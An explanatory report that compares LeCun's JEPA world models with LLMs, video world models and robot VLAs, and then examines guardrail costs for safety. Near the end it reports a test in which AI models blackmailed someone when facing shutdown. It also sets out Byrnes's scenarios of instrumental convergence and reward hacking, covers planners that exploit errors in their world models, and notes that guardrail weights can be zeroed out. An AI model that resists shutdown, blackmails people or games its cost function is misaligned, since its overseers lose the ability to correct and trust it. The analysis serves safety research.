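The large gain is on the task where the two versions mean almost exactly the same thing, and the other gains are about one point. The model in the last row is also a strange baseline, because DeepSeek reported that it solves 83.9% of a harder set of mathematics problems when it writes out its reasoning. Fine-tuning probably suppressed that reasoning, so we can infer little from an extra point about how the method would affect a good reasoning model.

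The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The method also doubles the training computation, although skipping the JEPA term on half or more of the batches avoids much of the increase and keeps the benefit. Most text doesn't come with a second version, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) identifies the need for naturally paired data as the main limitation.

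Huang and colleagues presented LLM-JEPA at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and others have built on it. *DLLM-JEPA* removes the need for pairs in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text, by adding different amounts of noise to a single text to make two versions. It gained 1.8 points on GSM8K. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) add a memory of earlier training pairs and report better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets. All three methods add to LLM training rather than replace it.

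### A small text JEPA against a 72-billion-parameter LLM

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published a more direct challenge to next-token prediction, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as models grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when trained on different kinds of data.

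Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealised conditions, a JEPA trained only on images and another trained only on text end up with the same representation, apart from a rotation. This happens because each JEPA learns to match two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two captions. Two captions of a beach describe the same beach in different words, so the text encoder learns to ignore the wording.

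They then show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA with badly chosen pairs. If h is the model's representation of the preceding text, w_y the vector for the correct token and w_v the vector for any token v, the ordinary LLM loss is:

L = −h·w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h·w_v)

The LLM training objective has two terms. The first pulls the representation of a text towards that of its next token, and the second prevents collapse. This objective is similar to LeCun's own, so the gap between the two agendas looks smaller than it does in his slides. But a text and its continuation share an author, a style and a vocabulary as well as a subject, so the LLM also learns to represent those.

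To test the theory, the pair trained a text JEPA with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. They compared it with DINOv2, an image encoder that has never processed text, using 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten most similar captions according to the text model, and counted the overlap.

| Text model | Parameters | Share of neighbours in common |
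|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15.1% |
| Next-token model, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Chance | | 1.0% |

On average, the JEPA and DINOv2 agreed on 1.8 of ten neighbours, while Qwen2.5 and DINOv2 agreed on 1.5. The JEPA scored about the same after 21.6 million training samples as the next-token model did after 900 million, which the paper reports as 42 times fewer samples.

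The test measures only agreement with an image model, so the result doesn't show that a small JEPA beats a large LLM at language. The JEPA can't write a sentence, answer a question or prove anything. Balestriero and LeCun had to attach a small Qwen model to produce the words for their image-captioning demonstration. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024.

The training texts matter too, because an image-captioning model generated two of the three descriptions of each image from the image itself. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with text-only paraphrases in a smaller experiment, the score fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. They acknowledge that the comparison with large LLMs depends on the captions. The comparison with the next-token model is sounder, because both models trained on the same texts. It is good evidence that well-chosen pairs teach a model about visible scenes more efficiently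 than next-token prediction does. Nobody has shown what the pairs would be for most of the tasks people use LLMs for.

*LaLa-World* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. An LLM writes several possible plans for a robot in ordinary language, and a latent world model predicts where each plan would lead and returns its cost. The LLM then revises its plans using those costs, and in the paper's examples the best cost falls from round to round. The LLM replaces the random sampling used in most JEPA planners, and the world model supplies the physical prediction that LeCun thinks LLMs lack. The world model's predictor can itself start from a pretrained Qwen language model.

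## How do rival world models and robot models compare?

Besides LLM labs, AMI's rivals include companies that agree with LeCun that machines need a model of the physical world, but build it by generating video or 3D scenes. They also include robotics teams, which have made fast progress with models that go straight from camera images to actions, without searching through possible plans.

### What counts as a world model?

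LeCun and his rivals disagree about what counts as a "world model". LeCun (2026) reserves the term for a model that predicts the consequences of actions so that a planner can search for good ones. He excludes video generators and simulators that try to reproduce a whole scene. In his September keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he told the audience to give up generative models (Leiphone, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

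Fei-Fei Li and her company use the term more broadly. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by what they produce:

- **Renderers** produce pixels for people to look at.
- **Simulators** produce a state, such as the shapes, positions and physical properties of objects, that a program can compute with.
- **Planners** produce actions.

AMI's robots would be planners in this scheme. Li considers simulators the most important type, because an accurate representation of the world's state can be used both to render images and to predict the consequences of an action. Li's company, World Labs, sells 3D worlds, so the argument also suits its business.

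LeCun objects mainly to simulating everything. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, Meta AI's summary of his 2022 proposal, called the world model "a kind of simulator" that covers only what matters for the current task.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, criticises both Li and LeCun. The laboratory argues that Li's scheme classifies outputs, though a single internal model could produce all three types. It also argues that LeCun dismisses reconstruction, though reconstruction is a good way to find out what information a representation has lost. It instead defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power. This definition covers nearly every system in this section, so it is little help in choosing between them.

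### Genie, Cosmos and Atlas

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 lets people explore a generated world in real time. It generates each frame based on the user's movements and up to a minute of what came before. According to The Decoder, its worlds stay consistent for several minutes. Google opened the system to paying US subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Users can now also start from a real place in Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

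Genie 3 takes movements as input, so it arguably meets the wording of LeCun's definition. But its output is video for a person to watch, and World Labs classifies it as a renderer because it has no explicit 3D structure. A planner could in principle compare its frames with a goal image, though Genie 3 would have to generate every frame for every candidate plan.

Nvidia's Cosmos models also generate video, mainly for use with robots and vehicles. *DUET-DINO* (2026) describes how robotics researchers use such models. WorldGym runs a robot's control program inside generated video to estimate how well it would do in reality. Ctrl-World ranks control programs in the same way and uses the generated attempts as extra training data. Cosmos Policy trains a Cosmos model to produce actions itself.

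World Labs introduced its newest model, Atlas, in September 2026 and released it in November. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model gives every input image a position in 3D space, then generates new views that fit the images it already has, up to a minute of video at a time. It can also produce explicit 3D output for use in other software.

In one of World Labs' own examples, Atlas accurately reproduced a garden from a single photograph but made up the buildings around it. With photographs of the two buildings added, it reproduced the entire scene correctly. A company that wants to train a robot in a copy of its warehouse would therefore need to photograph every part that matters, or the robot may practise around shelves that don't exist.

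World Labs agreed in September to become part of the chipmaker AMD, where Li will be chief scientist, and expected the deal to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026).

No common robot test exists for Genie 3, Atlas and the JEPA planners. Genie 3 and Atlas are judged mainly on their images, and the JEPA planners on whether a robot reaches its goal.

### Dreamer 4 and practice in imagination

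Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, first trains a generative model on recorded Minecraft video and the players' actions to predict what happens next. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside that model's predictions. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training, although it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

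A JEPA planner searches before every move, whereas Dreamer trains a policy in advance that can then act immediately. Dreamer's approach resembles LeCun's proposal to turn deliberate "Mode 2" plans into reactive "Mode 1" skills. However, the policy handles only the tasks it was trained on, while a JEPA planner can take a new goal photograph at any time.

Earlier versions of Dreamer have controlled physical robots. Wang and colleagues cite DayDreamer, which learned on a real robot with the help of imagined experience. There is no shared robot benchmark for Dreamer 4 and the 2026 JEPA planners. The older comparison between DreamerV3 and DINO-WM left out the rewards that Dreamer normally learns from.

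### How VLAs produce actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Engineers then train it on recordings of people operating robots, so it can turn an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" into robot movements.

Early VLAs wrote their movements as tokens, one after another. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, gives the number of passes through the network for one batch of movements:

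N = q · H · d

Here H is the number of time steps, d the number of values in each action, and q the number of tokens per value. With 16 steps, seven values and one token per value, the robot has to wait for 112 passes through a network with billions of parameters. RT-2, an early VLA from Google, produced only one to five actions per second.

Newer models such as π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, produce the whole batch at once with **flow matching**. Training mixes a correct action A with random noise ε:

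A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The network receives this mixture and learns to predict the direction from noise to action, A − ε. Suppose the correct action is 3 and the noise is 1. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 1.5, and the network should predict 2. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, typically about ten. As with diffusion models, different starting noise can lead to different actions.

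### World-action models

World-action models add a prediction of the future to this approach. Most start from a video generator, on the theory that a network that can generate video of a hand lifting a cup has already learned something useful about lifting cups.

Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *UniW(A)M*, trained one network to work in four ways:

1. It generates the future video and the actions together.
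2. It generates the video first, then works out which actions would produce it.
3. It generates actions only, having learned in training to predict what they would do to the scene.
4. It generates actions only, having learned in training to predict the video separately.

The last two are faster because the robot doesn't generate future video while it works. The team tested all four on folding clothes, folding boxes and clearing a table, with 20 trials per task.

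| Model | Type | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| UniW(A)M, video first | World-action model | 88.3% |
| UniW(A)M, video and actions together | World-action model | 86.7% |
| UniW(A)M, actions only, learned effects | World-action model | 81.7% |
| UniW(A)M, actions only, separate video | World-action model | 80.0% |
| WorldScape Policy 2.0 | Baseline | 76.7% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 65.0% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 53.3% |

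These tasks are much harder than the ones JEPA planners have attempted on real arms. Generating the video seems to help, but the difference between the first and fourth rows (53 versus 48 successes out of 60) could be due to chance.

### RoboJEPA against VLAs

Zholus and colleagues ran the best recent test comparing a JEPA planner with VLAs on a physical robot. They ran two VLAs on the same three tasks they used for RoboJEPA.

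| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Words | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Words | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA won easily on the two simpler tasks, but π0.5 succeeded twice as often on the hardest and most useful one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the VLAs did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data, which mostly shows objects being picked up and put somewhere. A planner given a goal image doesn't have to interpret the word. The researchers also warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since the models received different kinds of goals and different training.

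π0.5's results vary widely depending on who runs the test. It averaged 65% in the trials by Xu and colleagues and 86% in another team's tests, described below, but failed every lifting attempt here. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

The two-level HWM planner did better against a version of π0.5 in April, with a clear lead on the box and a negligible one on the cup. Together, the two tests suggest that JEPA planners can compete with VLAs on short tasks with one object, but neither test includes a task like folding clothes.

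### JEPA features against video codes

*La-JEPA* offers the closest comparison between JEPA representations and those of video generators. It isn't a planner. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *La-JEPA*, built a world-action model that predicts future V-JEPA 2.1 features instead of future video. One network learns to predict the features 32 frames ahead, a second learns to produce actions, and both use flow matching:

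L = MSE(v_f, z − ε_f) + MSE(v_a, A − ε_a)

MSE is the mean squared error, z is the future features, and v_f and v_a are the directions the two networks predict. The action network can use the first network's processing of the current image but never its predicted future, so the robot can skip the future prediction when it acts. But training on actions alone, without future prediction, lowered success by 2 to 5 points.

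The team then replaced the V-JEPA features with the compressed codes of Wan2.2, a video generator. These codes have to contain enough detail to rebuild the picture.

| Simulated test | V-JEPA features | Video codes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar scenes | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 79.5% | 68.9% |
| RoboTwin, familiar scenes | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| RoboTwin, with clutter and new textures | 33.1% | 4.7% |

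The difference is largest where the scene contains distractions, as LeCun would predict. This result is some of the best evidence so far that JEPA features help a robot ignore irrelevant detail. But it doesn't prove that JEPA training is the reason, because the two encoders also differ in their data and design. Another team reported a similar gain from DINO features, which come from a different training method.

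Generative models can also cope with distractions. Xu and colleagues trained UniW(A)M only on RoboTwin's clean scenes, and it succeeded 66.6% of the time in cluttered ones. The best La-JEPA scored 35.4% and π0.5 scored 46.0%. Separate teams ran these tests on models with different pretraining, but the result is evidence against a general claim that predicting video makes a robot easily distracted.

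More varied training data also shrinks the difference. When Clémente and colleagues trained La-JEPA on cluttered scenes too, its success rate averaged 93.7% across both kinds of scene, compared with 93.4% for ImageWAM, which builds on an image generator. These rates are nearly equal, so La-JEPA's remaining advantage was its smaller size, 2.8 billion parameters compared with ImageWAM's 8.6 billion.

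#### Four tasks on a real arm

Clémente and colleagues also compared a 1-billion-parameter La-JEPA with its rivals on a Franka arm, with 20 trials per task.

| Model | Fruit picking | Cube placing | Push-T | Setting out dishes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La-JEPA | 19 | 20 | **15** | 16 | **25 ms** |
| π0.5 | **20** | 20 | 11 | **18** | 72 ms |
| Faster-WAM | 18 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 51 ms |
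| Fast-WAM | 19 | 19 | 14 | 12 | 88 ms |

La-JEPA and π0.5 performed about equally well, succeeding in 70 and 69 of 80 trials. La-JEPA's policy was trained only on demonstrations of these four tasks, while π0.5 had also learned from a large collection of other robot data. Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM, which build on video generators, also lacked that extra robot data and did slightly worse. La-JEPA's developers ran the test, using one robot arm.

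They also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus that affects many published scores. Its software added stray text such as "light 1" to the robot's instructions in 8,493 of 10,030 test cases. Correcting this raised Fast-WAM's score from 51.5% to 70.8% and that of the largest La-JEPA tested there from 84.1% to 88.0%. La-JEPA thereby passed NowWAM, which is built on an image generator and scores 86.2% with or without the correction.

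### Is JEPA faster?

LeCun's camp often cites speed as an advantage of predicting representations. This advantage holds when both systems search in the same way, as in the older comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos. But JEPA planners are slower than models that don't search. The largest RoboJEPA takes several seconds per plan on a cluster of GPUs, while π0.5 takes 72 milliseconds on a single consumer card.

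Researchers have responded by reducing or removing the search. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) predicts the outcome of a complete action sequence in one go and averages 96.5% success on four simulated tasks. It succeeded 87.7% of the time on the tasks in its test platform that have a deadline. *WA-JEPA* (2026) generates the actions directly, without a search. It matched LeWorldModel's 96% on Push-T and took 32 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1,047 for LeWorldModel's search.

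Lee's system is very small, with under 20 million trainable parameters, and runs in 10 to 14 milliseconds on an Apple M4 chip. But it succeeded in only 40% of 200 long simulated tasks, which Lee acknowledges is below earlier results on the same tests.

A robot model's speed therefore depends more on whether it searches than on whether it predicts pixels or representations. Without search, La-JEPA is still 2 to 3.5 times as fast as the two video-based models in the table, mainly because it is smaller.

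### Looking inside the predictions

Engineers can directly watch a video-based model's prediction, such as a cup tipping over, but a JEPA prediction is a grid of numbers that must be decoded before they can view it. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video, and in those videos larger models tracked objects and contact more accurately.

The decoder that produces these pictures is itself a generative model. It turns five predictions per second into 20 frames, so it has to generate three frames between each prediction and the next. Some of the detail in a sharp image of a gripper holding a cup may therefore come from the decoder and not from the prediction that the planner used.

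Software can't easily determine from generated video where a cup is or how fast it is moving. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers that built world models of various kinds, and only six offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical properties while the model was running. They also found models in which the same action had different visible results at different times.

### New robots

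RoboJEPA was trained on 12 kinds of robot, from single arms to humanoids. It has a separate input layer for each known set of controls, so a new robot would need at least a new layer and some recordings to train that layer. Its planning tests used Franka arms, which were in the training data. La-JEPA's real-world trials used one arm. To test unfamiliar conditions, Xu and colleagues changed the clothes, boxes and backgrounds but not the robot.

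None of these experiments measures how many hours of recordings each approach needs before it works on a machine it has never controlled, which a factory operator would want to know. There is no common test for that. A-JEPA's predictions carried over to two unfamiliar robots, but its developers didn't use the predictions for control.

### The best case for generation

Robots lack training data, and generated worlds may supply it. A simulator built from photographs of a kitchen could let a robot practise a task thousands of times without damaging real objects. World Labs is working on this under the name real-to-sim-to-real. A video generator can already produce simulated attempts at a task for robots to train on. A JEPA can't make such data for other systems without a decoder.

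Generative models also have a longer record of improving predictably with scale. Zholus and colleagues note that researchers established scaling laws for image and video generation years ago, and that theirs is the first JEPA scaling law to correctly predict the errors of larger models. World Labs expects Atlas to keep improving with more computation, though its announcement gives no figures. RoboJEPA's error is already close to the lowest it can reach with the present data and training method.

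Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that the variety of the data limits what any model can learn, and that only the internet has enough variety. Both video generators and V-JEPA 2 can use internet video, so this is a reason to train on it but not to predict pixels. The stronger argument for generation is that companies can sell video and 3D scenes today, which pays for larger models. But Li herself writes that renderers can't be trusted to train robots, and that nearly all impressive robot demonstrations still come from tightly controlled laboratories.

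### Hybrids of JEPA and VLA

Many robotics teams now use parts of JEPA without adopting LeCun's whole design. Lee describes three examples. VLA-JEPA trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model to predict future states in a representation space. JEPA-VLA keeps the JEPA encoder frozen and feeds its features into an existing VLA. ACT-JEPA trains a policy to predict representations as well as imitate people.

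Two others resemble La-JEPA but keep a large pretrained network. JEPA-WAM builds on the language model Qwen2.5, and LeapBot-WA on a video generator. Clémente and colleagues compared all three on LIBERO-Plus, with the original faulty instructions:

| Model | Policy starts from | Total parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| La-JEPA, medium size | Random parameters | 1.0 billion | 82.5% |
| JEPA-WAM | Language model | 1.35 billion | 77.1% |
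| LeapBot-WA | Video generator | 10.4 billion | 71.7% |

On 20 RoboTwin tasks with the same training data, La-JEPA also beat JEPA-WAM by 95.2% to 79.9% in clean scenes and by 56.5% to 36.9% in cluttered ones. Evidently, a robot model with a good visual encoder doesn't need a large pretrained network, at least for tasks with plenty of demonstrations.

The hybrids lack the most distinctive feature of LeCun's planners, which is that a new task needs only a new goal. La-JEPA learned from about 50 demonstrations of each task even in RoboTwin's smaller training set. RoboJEPA can attempt a task that nobody has demonstrated from a photograph of the desired result, though it fails most pick-and-place attempts.

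## Would systems built this way be safer?

Because a JEPA planner searches for actions that meet a goal, engineers can add safety rules to the search. In a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) asked for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that LLM labs use to discourage harmful answers. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he gave LLMs as the example of the fine-tuning approach.

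His proposal, objective-driven AI, is to choose actions by minimising a task cost plus **guardrail costs** over predicted states:

minimise over a₀, …, a_{T−1}: C_task(ŝ_T) + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ·Gₖ(ŝₜ)

Here ŝₜ is the state that the world model predicts for step t, Gₖ measures how badly that state breaks rule k, and wₖ is the weight of that rule. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2023) applies the guardrail costs to every state in a plan, so passing through a dangerous state counts against a plan even if it ends in a good one. The system does this calculation each time it acts, whereas fine-tuning shapes behaviour in advance.

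### A knife, a person and a shortcut

Suppose a robot has to carry a knife past a person to a counter. The task cost is the arrival time in seconds. At any step where the blade is less than 50 cm from the person, the guardrail adds a penalty equal to the shortfall in metres.

The shortcut takes 4 seconds, and the world model predicts distances of 60, 10 and 40 cm along it, so the penalty is 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The detour takes 7 seconds and never comes within 50 cm.

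| Route | Time | Penalty | Total cost, weight 2 | Total cost, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | 0.5 | **5** | 9 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 7 | **7** |

With a weight of 2, the robot passes the blade within 10 cm of the person. When the detour takes 7 seconds, any weight above 6 prevents this. If a chair lengthens the detour to 12 seconds, even a weight of 10 doesn't prevent it.

A hard rule would reject every plan with a penalty above zero, whatever the delay. The robot would need a safe fallback, such as stopping, when no plan passes. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that a system of this kind cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. That describes a hard rule, although his slides show guardrails as costs.

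People also move. Suppose another route takes 5 seconds and passes 60 cm behind the person, who has a 10% chance of stepping back and causing a penalty of 0.5. With a weight of 10, the average cost is 5 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5.5, so a planner that minimizes average cost takes this route. The worst-case cost is 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10, so a planner that minimizes worst-case cost takes the detour. LeCun's 2023 slides allow for both kinds of planning, but most JEPA planners still predict only one future.

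### What has to go right

The guardrail protects the person only if all of the following hold:

- **The world model predicts the harm.** If it predicts that the person will stand still and they turn round, the penalty may stay at zero until the accident.
- **The cost recognises the harm in the representation.** The guardrail receives a list of numbers, and JEPA training may have dropped the ones that describe a thin blade or a hand.
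- **The guardrails are complete.** A rule about knives does nothing about boiling water.
- **The search doesn't exploit the model's errors.** Some plans look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

Hierarchical planning makes harm harder to recognise. LeCun's 2026 slides put guardrails at each level of a plan for a trip to Paris. But the upper levels leave out details such as the position of a blade, and the lowest level predicts only a short way ahead. A harm that develops slowly from small details could therefore go undetected at every level.

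### How a planner exploits errors

Suppose a safe plan has a cost of 7, which the model predicts correctly, and every dangerous plan has a true cost of 9. The model's predictions for dangerous plans are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares ten dangerous plans, the lowest predicted cost among them will typically be about 7.5, so it chooses the safe plan. If it compares 1,000, the lowest will typically be about 5.8, so it chooses a dangerous one.

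The planner can exploit the model's errors without any intent to do so. It keeps the plans with the lowest predicted costs, and some plans have low predicted costs only because the model underestimates them. A longer search can find more of these plans. Such a plan is an **adversarial example**, an input that an optimiser has adjusted until a network gives a confidently wrong answer.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out the current plan after every round of CEM search. In one task, an agent controlled with DINO-WM had to get through a door. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%.

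They traced this failure to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units per unit of action, but its stored position changed by only one. CEM had selected oversized actions that exploited the mismatch. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success only to 52%, and it didn't help in a task with a cube.

The team tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. No score calculated from the model's predictions reliably separated bad plans from good ones. Guardrails also depend on those predictions, so they may also miss bad plans, although the tests measured missed goals rather than injuries.

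To reduce the problem, Tian and colleagues used a small network that looks at two successive predicted states and infers the total movement between them. If the planned actions don't add up to that movement, the plan gets a penalty. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and it added very little planning time. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely had the problem.

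Planners that follow gradients can also exploit errors in the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, retrains the world model on corrected versions of the trajectories the planner produces. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) instead blocks the gradients that pass through the model's input states, so the optimiser can't use them to exploit the model's brittle spots. Both methods leave fewer errors to exploit, but neither guarantees that none remain.

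Replanning also helps. With shorter searches and a chance to replan, the agent in the door task succeeded 88% of the time even without the new check. But replanning can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a robot cutting someone.

### Byrnes's critique

Even a system with a perfect world model would need the right cost functions. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them for a highly capable machine. He makes two main arguments against the 2022 design, which has a fixed intrinsic cost and a trained critic.

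One concern is **instrumental convergence**, the idea that almost any goal makes it useful to keep running, gain resources and stop others from changing the goal. This applies to the drives LeCun suggested, such as hunger and curiosity. A robot whose cost function penalizes a low battery has a reason to secure a power supply that people can't cut off. Removing hunger wouldn't solve this, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. Curiosity may also have to stay, because the machine may need it to learn.

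The other argument is about kindness. LeCun suggests making the cost low when nearby people are happy or praise the machine, but he doesn't explain how. In Byrnes's attempt to fill in the details, people rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The machine could then achieve a very low cost by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it.

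The rating network would have to score situations unlike any that people had labelled, and the critic would have to score plans unlike any the system had tried. A planner with a wide range of options would tend to find the cases where either one is wrong. Tian and colleagues measured this effect for errors about how things move, and Byrnes expects it for errors about what is good.

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the rating network generalise, but people would then have to label representations they can't read. The representations would also change as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. Another commenter suggested updating the world model so slowly that its overseers could keep up, which would give up much of the fast adaptation LeCun wants.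 A longer response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture that might address the problems.

Today's JEPA planners have neither built-in drives nor a critic, so Byrnes's scenarios don't describe them. But a broad enough task creates the same incentives, so his critique applies more as the systems become more capable. Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, because people are sometimes kind. He wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system.

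### Laws and turbojets

LeCun does not appear to have replied to Byrnes directly, but he has answered similar worries elsewhere. He told TIME that designing guardrails is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". Societies manage with imperfect laws partly because they amend them when someone finds a loophole, and partly because most people have some idea of what the law is for and don't want to hurt others. A planner has only the formula, so it will choose a harmful plan if that plan scores best under the formula.

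LeCun also compares AI to turbojets. He argues that engineers made jets very safe over decades of careful work, even though it is easy to imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to explode. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died in this process of trial and error. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in another session he credited regulation as well as engineering.

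The turbojet comparison fits the robot with the knife, because engineers can investigate an accident and change the guardrail. It fits Byrnes's scenario less well, because a turbojet can't act to prevent its own repair.

LeCun responds to fears of an AI takeover by arguing that intelligence doesn't imply a desire to dominate. He says orangutans are smart but have no such desire because they aren't a social species. Byrnes could agree, since his argument requires only that control is useful for some other goal. A guardrail would have to rule out seeking control, and LeCun's slides give no formula for such a guardrail.

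In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said people would remain the "boss" of AI systems smarter than themselves. He also wants AI to predict how reliable its own predictions are. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, he said, the system should try the action and learn from the result. This is sensible for a baby dropping toys from a highchair, but a robot holding a knife should keep away from people when its predictions are uncertain.

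### Guardrails on a parking robot

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tested a simple guardrail cost and a more cautious method on three simulated parking tasks, using a frozen LeWorldModel and 96 scenarios per task. An attempt counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, with a trailer, jackknifed.

In the simple version, a trained probe estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from predicted representations, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a predicted collision. This is close to what LeCun proposes.

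The cautious version, JEPA-Shield, turns the predicted representations into physical positions and adds a margin for error. The team compared predictions with actual outcomes on 1,000 recorded trajectories held out from training, found the largest scaled error in each, and chose a margin that covered about 95% of those errors. The shield keeps a movement only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards, even if the prediction were off by the full margin.

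| Task | Penalty: unsafe | Penalty: parked | Shield: unsafe | Shield: parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 29.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Tractor with trailer | 41.7% | 35.4% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 12.5% | 57.3% | 0% | 99.0% |

The penalty was already large, so the unsafe attempts probably came more from wrong predictions than from a low penalty weight. The shield was both safer and better at parking. None of its 288 attempts was unsafe, which is an excellent result, though the true rate of unsafe attempts could still be as high as about 1%.

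The 95% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the recorded ones, and it covers only plans carried out without replanning. It also assumes that the system detects obstacles correctly and that they stay still, so it doesn't cover a person who steps back towards the knife.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) kept the safety check in representation space. They trained a JEPA world model and used labelled images to train a classifier to recognise forbidden states. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. A planner that applied the rule to its predicted path kept to the limit in 25% to 31% of trials, depending on the version. Adding calibrated margins for prediction error raised this to 94%, and the arm still reached the goal in 97% of trials.

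In a task where a rope had to avoid an obstacle, adding margins raised the safety rate from 69–78% to 100%. In a task with a simpler rule about a joint's angle, the planner was safe in every trial even without margins. A guardrail without margins can therefore be enough when predictions are accurate, but engineers need evidence of that accuracy for each task.

There is little evidence that JEPA systems are safer. Both teams ran their safety tests in simulation, with a few rules that they knew in advance and no people nearby. Their results support adding margins and a backup plan to a JEPA planner rather than trusting a guardrail cost by itself. Neither team tested whether guardrails could control a much more capable machine.

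### Compared with LLM safety

LeCun points to a weakness in fine-tuning. Developers can train an LLM on common questions, he told Manyika, but there is always a long tail of prompts they didn't cover. He was discussing nonsensical answers, but the same applies to harmful ones. An explicit guardrail has an advantage when engineers can write the rule directly, such as a limit on a speed that a sensor measures. They can also change the rule without retraining the world model.

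A guardrail that has to be learned can also fail on the long tail of rare cases that its training examples don't cover. Nath and colleagues' classifier learns which states are forbidden only from labelled examples, and examples for a rule like "don't upset the patient" would be much harder to label than examples for a rule about a gripper's height.

LLMs have an advantage too, because their reasoning and outputs are often in words that people or other programs can check. These checks are only partial, since the written reasoning may leave out what actually led to an answer. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of 16 models in which some behaved harmfully when they faced shutdown. Claude blackmailed someone in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded it was a test. This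 was a failure of safety training, but researchers could at least compare the model's stated view of the situation with its behaviour.

Tran worries that JEPAs will be harder to inspect, and says that when one fails, there is no output to examine, only the consequence. That overstates the problem, since Kim and colleagues converted predictions into positions before the vehicle moved, although such a probe can recover only the kinds of information it was trained to recover. Tran also reports the opposite view from Nabla, AMI's partner, which expects an explicit internal state to give regulators a clear audit trail. The trail would record every predicted state and its cost-function value, but regulators would need reliable decoders to interpret those states.

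Developers can also give an LLM agent a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not change what the agent does. A JEPA planner largely avoids the problem of ignoring predictions because it chooses actions by their predicted cost, but this doesn't protect it against wrong predictions.

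Guardrails that work only at planning time are also easy to remove. Anyone who downloads an open planner can set a guardrail's weight to zero without retraining anything. People can also remove the safety training from an open LLM, but this usually takes some further training. LeCun wants the best models to be open, so his design would have to rely on users, or on the law, to keep the guardrails on.
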